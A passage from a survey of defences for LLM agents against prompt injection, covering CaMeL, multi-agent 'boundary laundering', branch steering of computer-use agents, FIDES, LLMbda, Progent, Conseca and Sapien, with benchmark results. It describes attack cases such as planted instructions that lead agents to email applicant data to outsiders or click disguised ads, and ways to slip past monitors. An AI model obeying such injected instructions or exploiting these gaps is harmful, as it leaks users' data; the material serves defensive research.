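Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut task completion by almost half. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, for instance by paying a bill, and the policies forbid using untrusted content that way. The structure alone stops most attacks because in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call or file read that a normal plan for the user's task would not contain. The completion rates are imprecise because there were only 16 banking tasks, each run three times. Some attack runs also did not finish.

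*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports a lower completion rate on the full benchmark. With no attack present, its adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The completion rate evidently depends a good deal on the model, policies and setup, but the attack success rate is consistently close to zero.

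Low attack success rates on AgentDojo are weak evidence by themselves. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also blocked every attack by having a language model remove suspicious instructions from tool outputs, and their agent completed 74.1 per cent of tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, and found faults in how it measured success. In CaMeL's own evaluation, AgentDojo counted two injections as successful, but in one of them the agent had only quoted a hotel review word for word. Unlike such a filter, CaMeL has a security argument that also covers attacks nobody has tried, provided its assumptions hold.

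### When CaMeL agents work together

Many agent systems use an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among specialist agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system isn't secure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. They asked an orchestrator to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator included the summary in its message to a notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request and planned both a Slack message to Julie and an email to the outsider.

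The researchers call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for another. They also prove that it is hard to avoid. Suppose an agent has a tool that returns untrusted data. If this first agent can call a second, a user can ask it to put that data into the second agent's instructions. If the second agent calls the first instead, a user can ask the caller to do so twice and build the second instruction from the first answer. Any such system with at least two agents therefore lacks control-flow integrity if users can make these kinds of requests.

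Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries a message with instructions for the receiving agent's planning model, and the interpreter refuses any message that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data that the planning model never sees. For example, the message might contain only an instruction to send "the provided content" to "the recipient", with both values in the data channel. The current version builds on CaMeL's interpreter, so it could still miss the kind of flow in the bank balance example.

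The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with no data policies in any of the systems.

| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Each agent runs CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL's help, so this test cannot show what CaMeL adds for that model. The researchers warn against concluding that the model is immune in general, because attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition.

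Task completion fell less with stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for several agents, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over the five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In some cases, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned something similar, and the orchestrator's program continued without detecting the substitution.

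### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Better models will not remove this difficulty entirely, because some requests do not contain enough information for a complete plan. Suppose the retailer's manager tells her assistant to deal with the morning's letters. The planning model has to write the program without seeing any of them. It can prepare branches for refunds, delivery questions and complaints, and have the reading model sort the letters among them. But if a customer reports that a toy's battery has caught fire and the plan has no branch for that, the assistant cannot work out a suitable response. The plan could at least send every unusual letter to a clerk.

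In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) identify incomplete plans as a basic challenge in controlling an agent's access. They distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that may grant authority. For example, a customer's letter could help the assistant find the right order, but only the retailer's policy determines whether the assistant may pay a refund. The agent can then use what it reads, but somebody still has to decide in advance what each source may influence.

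Sometimes users also want an agent to follow instructions it finds. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents learn to use a tool from its documentation, which is a set of outside instructions. They compare this with programs that load more code while running. Such programs usually restrict what the new code can do, as web browsers do with scripts from other sites. CaMeL is stricter because instructions from untrusted sources never reach its planner.

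*AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences on tasks in which the agent must adapt to what it discovers, including helpful instructions. Nearly all the defences that did well on earlier benchmarks struggled. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark paper, CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any model tested, and no attacks on it succeeded. That security score is meaningless because an agent that completes no tasks is useless. The need to adapt may not be the only reason CaMeL failed, since it also failed the 18 of 60 tasks that *AutoDojo* classifies as fully specified by the user's request. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on AgentDyn because each group of tasks would have needed extensive policies, so missing or unsuitable policies may explain some of the failures.

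*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A planning model writes a program in advance that covers many situations the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. A separate vision model examines the screen, and its answers determine which branch the program takes. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system retained up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models.

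A plan with more branches gives an attacker more to choose from. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues built an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The attacker added nothing to the plan, so control-flow integrity held. CaMeL's policies are also difficult to apply here because a click at given coordinates could dismiss a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, but they designed attacks to get past both checks.

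*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, which sets limits for each branch before the program runs. It enforces them on the web requests and tool calls that the agent's clicks produce, where the destination is visible. COBRA could prevent a branch for dismissing cookie notices from visiting unrelated sites, even if the advertisement fooled the vision model. The planner still has to anticipate which sites and actions each branch will legitimately need. FIDES, a related design that tracks the origin of data throughout an agent's work, instead lets the planner choose one step at a time but hides the tool outputs from it. According to Foerster and colleagues, FIDES too has difficulty when the necessary steps appear only in untrusted data.

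## FIDES and LLMbda: tracking where data came from and where it may go

CaMeL's records of sources and permitted readers apply a theory from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). The theory gives each piece of data a label and orders the labels by how restrictive they are. Data may flow only to a label at least as restrictive as its own. A value computed from two sources gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. An order in which any two labels have a join is, roughly, a lattice.

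### A small lattice

For an agent, a useful label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. If the only possible readers are a customer, a clerk and an accountant, there are eight sets of readers and therefore sixteen labels, ranging from "trusted, readable by all three" to "untrusted, readable by nobody". The join of two labels is untrusted if either label is untrusted, and its readers are the people included in both.

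Suppose the retailer's assistant summarises a customer's letter together with an internal note about his earlier refunds.

| Text | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's letter | Untrusted | Customer, clerk |
| Internal note | Trusted | Clerk, accountant |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Clerk |

In symbols, where ⊔ means join:

(untrusted, {customer, clerk}) ⊔ (trusted, {clerk, accountant}) = (untrusted, {clerk})

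The assistant may send the summary to the clerk but not to the customer, because the summary could repeat something from the note. It also must not treat the summary as a trusted reason to pay a refund, because a stranger wrote part of the material.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) introduced the standard guarantee for such systems, called noninterference. A system has noninterference if changing only the inputs that an observer may not see never changes what that observer sees. Applied to trust, the definition requires that changing only the untrusted inputs leave every trusted output unchanged. For the retailer, strict noninterference would mean that nothing a customer writes could affect whether he gets a refund. A useful assistant therefore needs exceptions, and its security depends on how well the owner controls them.

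### How FIDES handles a task

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft whose planning model chooses one tool call at a time.

1. Each tool labels the data it returns, field by field where necessary. The permitted readers of an email, for example, are its sender and recipients. The user's request normally starts out trusted and public.
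2. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything in it. FIDES cannot trace which parts of the conversation a language model used, so everything the planning model writes gets the label of the whole conversation.
3. When a tool returns a field that would tighten the conversation's label, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The other fields remain visible.
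4. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool unopened, or have a separate model without tools extract something from it into a new variable. It can also open a variable, but then the conversation takes on that variable's label.
5. FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from a trusted conversation. An outbound message may go only to people permitted to read its contents. Depending on the tool, the owner can require both conditions or accept either.

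As in Willison's dual-model pattern, the planning model can limit the separate model's answer to yes or no, or to an item from a fixed list. FIDES records the form of the answer in the answer's label, so a policy can allow more uses of an untrusted yes-or-no answer than of an untrusted paragraph.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read her three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The separate model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the planning model opens that answer. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planning model passes unopened to the calendar. A strict policy would block the calendar call, because the yes came from an untrusted email. A more lenient policy could allow it, on the grounds that a single bit can hardly carry an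 instruction.

### Explicit secrecy

FIDES aims for explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that any sequence of operations the agent carries out would produce the same publicly visible data if it were run on data that differed only in its secrets. This prevents secrets from being copied into public places, but it doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of operations.

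Suppose an agent forwards a public newsletter to an outsider only if a customer's bank balance exceeds £10,000. The newsletter contains no secrets, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above that amount. Explicit secrecy permits this leak. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid the agent from using any tool that writes public data after using one that may read secrets. They define explicit secrecy formally and prove a supporting lemma, but do not give a full proof that FIDES satisfies the definition. Their model treats the language model as deterministic and leaves out side channels such as timing.

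On AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and an attack that assumes knowledge of the agent's tools, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES when both ran without policy checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables mainly help the agent complete more tasks while the checks are on. The counts exclude attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful but the researchers judged were not, such as a call that the policy had blocked.

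The test favoured FIDES in one respect. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if AgentDojo put an injection there in at least one attack, and an owner has no such list for her own mail and files. The tested payment policy checked only that the call came from a trusted conversation, not where the account number came from. If the planning model passed on an account number from a tampered file without reading it, the policy would allow the payment. Costa and colleagues describe a stricter version that also requires trusted arguments. They left restricted answers, such as yes or no, out of the tested system, so the results don't show that such answers are safe.

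### LLMbda and its theorem

Garby and colleagues, who found the gaps in CaMeL's tracking, designed LLMbda to provide a stronger guarantee for a wider range of agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language used to prove things about programs. An LLMbda program can send a prompt to a language model, run code from the reply, copy the conversation to ask a side question, and clear a conversation. A developer can keep a customer's letter away from the planning model by copying the conversation, clearing the copy, and asking about the letter there. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their design, whereas LLMbda developers can program it to suit the task.

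Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. When a program branches on a secret, the interpreter does not let that branch add messages to a public conversation. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false, then, if a secret is true, tells it that x is true, and then asks for x. The interpreter stops the program at the second message if the secret is true and lets it finish otherwise. An observer can therefore learn one bit from whether the program finishes, and the main theorem allows this leak.

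The theorem concerns any LLMbda program and any two starting points that look the same to an observer. Language models answer at random to some extent, so the theorem compares the probabilities of the results that the observer could see. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of result q from the two starting points, and let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that each run never finishes, including when a check stops it. Then:

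½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂)/2

If every run finishes, the right-hand side is zero and the observer sees the same distribution of results. If 2 per cent of runs fail to finish from one starting point and 4 per cent from the other, the two distributions differ by at most 3 percentage points. The theorem applies to trust as well as secrecy, so in a program without exceptions, attackers who change untrusted inputs can affect trusted results only within this bound.

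Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has verified the theorem. Garby and colleagues also wrote the interpreter in Lean and proved that it matches the mathematical definition of the language. This partly meets Anderson's second requirement, a demonstration that the system as built corresponds to the model.

The guarantee holds even if the language model misbehaves, including when the model writes the code that runs. It requires correct labels at each source of data and proper checks in the tools that cause outside effects. The proof also assumes that all data sources are part of the program. This was true in the AgentDojo tests because the researchers wrote the simulated bank in LLMbda. The proof would not cover a real bank's servers, and it does not cover the code that sends prompts to the model over the network.

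### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels become more restrictive as data mixes, and they stay that way unless the system allows exceptions. Once an agent has read one untrusted letter, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, and any tool that requires a trusted conversation cannot run. Costa and colleagues measure how much this limits an ordinary agent and how much of the lost capability FIDES recovers by hiding data in variables.

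| Tasks completed, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent, checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, FIDES, checks on | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

FIDES beat the ordinary agent with checks by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o, and by 16 with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that was better at using the variables. The travel tasks were the exception, because many of their tools could run in an untrusted conversation anyway. How much the objection matters therefore depends on the type of task. The planning model must see the data to choose its next step in 5 per cent of the office tasks, but in about 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks.

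Some of the refusals are correct. Garby and colleagues report that another system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. Its developers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". An agent that makes any payment requested in a stranger's file is unsafe, even if the payment counts as a success on a benchmark.

Other refusals block safe work, so a system can allow two kinds of exception. Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted, and declassification lets more people read secret data. Suppose the retailer's assistant sorts letters into four categories and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. A tool that requires a trusted subject line would reject the category because it comes from an untrusted letter. If the program endorses the category only after checking that it is one of the four, the letter's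 author has at most two bits of influence over the subject line (log₂ 4 = 2).

In LLMbda, each endorsement is an explicit instruction in the program, so a reviewer can find it. A second theorem limits the damage from a bad endorsement. Secrets remain as well protected as before, whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and however the program endorses them. The theorem cannot ensure that an endorsed payment instruction is genuine.

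Garby and colleagues tested this with an agent, RANDORI, whose planning model can include endorsements in the code it writes. RANDORI first runs its code in an artificial environment, so error messages from the real one never reach the planning model. Using Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, RANDORI completed 31 of 48 runs of banking tasks with endorsement and 26 without. CaMeL completed 18 with its policies on. The 95 per cent margins of error exceed 20 percentage points, so the benefit of endorsement in particular is uncertain.

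Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on RANDORI succeeded. Both replaced a payment file, an attack that CaMeL's threat model excludes, and the checks would have blocked both if the data had not been endorsed. An injection cannot control what is endorsed, because the planning model writes the endorsements before it receives any outside data. But the language does not stop the planning model from endorsing too much, so that model becomes part of the trusted computing base for decisions that depend on endorsed data.

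### Asking people less often

Prudentia instead lets the user decide whether to endorse. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built it on FIDES in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, and told the planning model the policies and the current label of its conversation. The model can therefore avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. Before opening one, it has to explain why this is necessary and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

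It can then ask the user to endorse the data. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items that each require a consequential action. If the agent opens the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve all ten actions. If she endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten after one question. This reduces approval fatigue but makes each answer matter more, since a user who overlooks an eleventh item planted by an attacker won't be asked to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so users approve each disclosure separately.

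They counted how many approvals each agent would need for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

| Agent | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2 per cent of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7 per cent. These figures assume that users approve every legitimate request and reject every malicious one, but Anthropic's testers did far worse with permission prompts. No people took part in the experiment, so it shows that Prudentia would interrupt users less often, but not whether they would answer more carefully.

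Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. Depending on the model and site, between 14.6 and 61.1 per cent of attacks diverted an ordinary agent. None succeeded against Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. But the benchmark has only two user tasks, commenting on a post and upvoting one, and the agent can do both without reading what other users have written. The result therefore shows that hiding untrusted text can stop these attacks when the task doesn't depend on that text.

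*APPA* (2026) deals with what happens after a tool call is blocked. Like FIDES, it checks a proposed call against the label of the work so far, but it also considers what the tool is expected to add and what the agent has already done. It then checks the actual result before adding it to the agent's context. When a call fails the check, *APPA* searches a registered set of steps for a permitted way to continue. At the retailer, one such step might send a disputed refund to a clerk, whose approval would let the assistant continue. Recovery is possible only where a safe route exists, and any registered step that loosens a label is an exception that somebody has to justify.

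### The authority of a yes

An answer limited to yes or no can still decide something it shouldn't. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to send the customer list to an outside analyst if the legal department has approved it. The assistant searches the mailbox and asks the separate model whether approval has arrived. The analyst has sent an email falsely claiming that the legal department approved, so the separate model answers yes.

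The answer has the right form and contains only one bit. If the policy treats a single bit as harmless, the conversation still counts as trusted after the planning model opens the answer. The analyst isn't a permitted reader of the customer list, but the policy Costa and colleagues tested allows an outgoing email if either the recipient is a permitted reader or the conversation is trusted. With an added exception for yes-or-no answers, that policy would let the assistant send the whole list. The same bit would do little harm if it only chose between two polite acknowledgements, so the number of bits is a poor measure of the possible damage.

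Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls this problem authority laundering, where a value that should serve only as evidence gains the power to authorise an action. In the paper's design, untrusted data may fill only the field for which a policy has released it. For example, a file path from an error log may determine which file the agent opens, but it cannot mark a change as approved or determine which tool the agent runs. Approval has to come from a trusted record, and the decision to act at all needs its own authorisation.

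In 400 test runs with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro observed no action that got past these checks, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. The design still relies on the owner to keep accurate approval records and write sound rules for releasing data. For the customer list, the assistant would have to look up the approval in a register that only the legal department can change. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between influencing a decision and granting authority, and this distinction applies even to trusted sources. For example, a company directory can identify the right recipient but cannot approve a further disclosure.

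## Progent and Conseca: written rules for every tool call

CaMeL changes how an agent plans, and FIDES needs a label on every data source. A less intrusive approach leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of rules just before it runs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which a developer can insert between an existing agent and its tools. Ordinary code can check a tool call because the call has a name and typed arguments, but it cannot check the model's reasoning.

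### Rules over tools and arguments

A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. A rule can also specify whether a blocked call stops the agent, is referred to the user or returns an error message. By default, the agent gets a message with the reason for the block and a reminder of its task, so it can try something else.

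Suppose the retailer's manager asks her assistant to refund up to £30 on order 1043 for a broken lamp. The refund tool pays only the card that paid for the order. In simplified notation, the policy could be:

```
Fixed rule, written by the manager
1. forbid issue_refund when amount > 50
     fallback: "Refunds over £50 are not allowed."

Task rules, written by a language model
2. allow read_order   when order = 1043
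3. allow issue_refund when order = 1043 and amount <= 30
```

| Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|
| Refund £30 on order 1043 | Allowed by rule 3 |
| Refund £5,000 on order 1043 | Denied by rule 1, and the assistant receives the message |
| Refund £42 on order 1043 | Blocked unless somebody approves a wider version of rule 3 |

The third call could be legitimate. When the assistant reads the order, it may find that the customer also paid £12 for postage. Progent lets a language model propose changes to the task rules as the agent learns more, so the model could propose raising the limit in rule 3 to £42. If the manager approves, the refund goes through, and rule 1 still blocks any refund above £50.

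In Shi and colleagues' algorithm, the task rules can't override a fixed rule that forbids a call, but they can allow a call that matches no fixed rule. The combined policy can therefore allow more than the fixed rules do, although the paper states that it never can. This is why the manager has to write her £50 cap on refunds as a forbid rule. If she had written "allow refunds up to £50" instead, a £200 refund would match no fixed rule, and a carelessly written task rule could allow it.

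### Who may widen a policy

An attacker also wants the policy to change, and his request arrives the same way as a legitimate one, in the result of a tool call. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks her agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, so the agent needs permissions that nobody could have predicted from the user's request. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

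Progent separates proposing a change from accepting it. After a tool call, a language model first decides whether the policy may need updating, without seeing the result of the call. If so, the model reads the result and writes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts the new policy P′ automatically only when

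A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

For the postage refund, the solver checks whether every call with "order = 1043 and amount ≤ 42" also satisfies "order = 1043 and amount ≤ 30". A £42 refund fails the second condition, so the change needs approval. Lowering the limit to £25 would take effect immediately. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, even if an injection fully controls the model that writes the updates. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

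The property covers only changes to a policy, so it does not guarantee that the first version was narrow enough. It also depends on Progent's code matching the algorithm, which a machine-checked monitor could establish. The solver can detect that a change widens the policy, but someone must still judge whether the wider policy is appropriate.

### What the tests of Progent measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. The results in the table use policies generated by GPT-4o.

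| Benchmark and agent's model | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On AgentDojo the researchers also gave every agent a fixed rule allowing harmless read-only tools.

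Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request to widen a policy, to represent a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore gave no protection in these runs, and the low attack rates depended on GPT-4o writing sensible rules. The results are evidence that GPT-4o writes policies fairly well. Injections written to make it permit more tools raised the attack rate only slightly. Fewer than 5 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, whichever of the tested models wrote the policies. When they kept the first policy for the whole task, 2.5 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded.

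Security improved further when the researchers rejected every widening of the policy, and no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each proposed widening. But the second result depends largely on the researchers' assumption that the reviewer would never permit payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject a malicious address. Only 6 per cent of updates widened the policy, so a reviewer would have relatively few requests to consider, which should help limit approval fatigue.

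On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of tools the task needed. Handwritten rules stopped all of them. Progent does not address attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a hotel listing that persuades a booking agent to choose it over other valid options. Shi and colleagues removed two such attacks from AgentDojo.

### Conseca and trusted context

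Progent's policy model reads untrusted text when it updates the rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose Conseca, which keeps untrusted text, such as an instruction in an email, away from the policy model but still lets the agent read anything it needs. When a user makes a request, the policy model, which is separate from the agent, writes a policy from the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer has chosen to trust. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy.

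For each tool, Conseca's policy specifies whether the agent may use it, which text patterns the arguments must match, and the reason for these rules. In one example, Alice asks her agent to reply to urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail as Alice to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids deletion because the task does not require it. The developer can ask Alice to approve the policy before the agent starts. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, Conseca returns the reason so that the agent can try a different action.

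The developer has to decide which context is safe to give the policy model. Tsai and Bagdasarian trusted file names in their prototype. If an agent saved an attachment under a name its sender chose, that name could reach the policy model during a later task. Trusting less context makes this harder but gives the policy model less information. If Alice asks for "the tasks requested in my manager's email", the model cannot predict from that request alone which permissions those tasks will need.

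Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent that ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and managed files and email on a Linux computer. They gave it 20 tasks, such as backing up important files, and ran each five times.

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, forbidding every change | 0 of 20 | Yes |
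| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

Conseca completed about as many tasks as the permissive policy while blocking the forwarding. It failed some tasks because its policy forbade steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the simple agent could not find another way.

The security test used one planted email that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked this in every task except the one that asked the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary, and one email is not enough to estimate how often attacks would succeed. The test does show why a fixed rule on forwarding cannot suit every task.

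### The two systems as security games

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) compares Progent and Conseca using a method from cryptography that defines security as a game between a system and an attacker. A predicate φ is true when a result is helpful and harmless for a given request and context. A system is p-complete if φ is true with probability at least p when nobody attacks. In the security game, the attacker may have powers such as inserting text into the context, and wins by making φ false. The attacker's advantage is how much the probability of winning exceeds 1 − p, the highest failure rate allowed without an attack.

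In these terms, both systems place a filter after the model that proposes actions.

| | Progent | Conseca |
|---|---|---|
| Where the policy sits | Between the agent and its tools | Between the planner and the component that runs its actions |
| Who writes it | The owner writes fixed rules, and a model writes task rules | A model, from trusted context |
| Who may change it during a task | The model may narrow it, and an approver may widen it | Nobody, in the prototype |
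| What the attacker controls | Data that tools return | Context the developer does not trust |

Both systems assume that the user's request is honest. Neither is designed to withstand the stronger attacker in the formal game, who also chooses the request and so can usually obtain a policy that permits what he wants.

The main theorem concerns systems that divide the work between a model that proposes results and another that accepts or rejects them. If the two components meet their own objectives with probabilities p₁ and p₂ when nobody attacks, the combined system satisfies

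p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

Two components that each succeed 99 per cent of the time therefore succeed together at least 98 per cent of the time. Under attack, the combined system's chance of failing is likewise at most the sum of the two components' chances of failing. This lets a designer study the components separately, but the theorem doesn't give either probability. Villa and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can program φ, since people disagree about what is helpful or harmful. If an injection takes over the proposing model, that model's failure probability approaches 1 and the bound becomes useless, even though the filter may still block the harm.

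Under the paper's assumptions, a classifier can hardly do better than chance if it almost perfectly hides whether any single item was in its training set. This supports keeping private data out of training, but it gives no reason to trust a filter on tool calls.

Villa and colleagues have concerns about the policy writers in both systems. They recommend that a separate model review each update to a Progent policy, because an injection could trick the updating model into relaxing it. They cite Progent under an earlier title and do not discuss its solver, which already detects every update that loosens the policy. A separate reviewer could still help decide which of those updates to approve. They also object that Conseca adds a new target for attack by using one language model to protect another. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include both of Conseca's, offers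 an answer: the policy writer receives no untrusted text, and turning one request into rules is a much narrower job than carrying out a long task. This addresses the concern about injection, but the policy writer can still make mistakes.

### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

Villa and colleagues also warn that a hijacked planner could work out what Conseca permits and combine several harmless-looking actions into an attack. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit, giving the example of flooding an inbox with emails that may each be harmless. The refund policy above has the same gap, since rule 3 allows any number of £30 refunds on order 1043.

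Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues propose, addresses this with policies that describe whole sequences of calls. A simplified policy for the lamp could be:

```
read_order(order = 1043) @ o  then  issue_refund(order = 1043, amount <= o.price)
```

The assistant must read the order first. Sapien saves the result as `o` and checks the refund against the price in it. Because the sequence contains only one refund, Sapien forbids a second. The policy model can write this rule before anybody knows the price, whereas Progent would ask its model to revise the rules after the assistant had read the order. However, each Sapien policy covers only one task. If two hundred letters start two hundred tasks, each task could get a refund, so the retailer would still need a separate daily limit.

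Sapien can also leave a gap in a policy and fill it later. For Alice's to-do list, the policy could first allow the agent to read the list, and Sapien could then add rules for the items on it. This lets anyone who can edit the list influence those rules.

Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies more severely than Shi and colleagues tested Progent's. They assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Across four models, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62 to 85 per cent, about twice as many as a simple list of allowed tools. The remaining 15 to 38 per cent of Toolathlon attacks would have been possible even with every rule correctly enforced. Agents completed nearly as many tasks under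 the policies as they did without restrictions.

Other monitors consult a record of what the agent has done. Zhou and Zhang describe one by Palumbo and colleagues that evaluates Datalog policies over graphs of events. Datalog is a logic language that derives new facts from recorded ones, and it can follow a connection through any number of steps. If the graph records which earlier results each event used, the retailer could write:

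```
derived(X, Y) :- used(X, Y).
derived(X, Z) :- used(X, Y), derived(Y, Z).
deny(M) :- mail_to(M, C), outside(C), derived(M, L), letter_from(L, D), C != D.
```

The first two lines define when one event derives from another, directly or through intermediate steps. The third line denies a message to an outside recipient if the message derives from somebody else's letter. It would stop the assistant from sending a customer's letter to a stranger, even after summarising the letter and saving the summary in a file, provided the monitor observes each of those steps. The monitor also cannot determine which letters influenced a model's reply, so to be safe it must treat every letter in the conversation as an influence, as FIDES does.

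Keeping a history also creates timing problems. Suppose the retailer limits refunds to £1,000 a day and has already paid £960. If two copies of the assistant each request a £40 refund and the monitor checks both against the same £960 total, both pass and the day's refunds reach £1,040. According to Zhou and Zhang, the security result for Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets and past actions, assumes that the monitor admits actions one at a time.

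*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes history-based rules easier to deploy. A central server checks calls from many agents, and its rules can refer to the agent's identity, the destination and earlier actions in the session. Connecting an agent takes about ten lines of code. Luo and colleagues report no tests of how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

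### Who writes the rules

Hand-written rules did best on ASB, and Tsai and Bagdasarian agree that a security expert would ideally write a policy for every situation. No company could afford to have experts do this for an assistant that accepts any request. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes a compromise in which developers or language models write policies for each application in advance, with different rules for different user intentions. This gives people time to review the policies, but developers have to anticipate what users will want.

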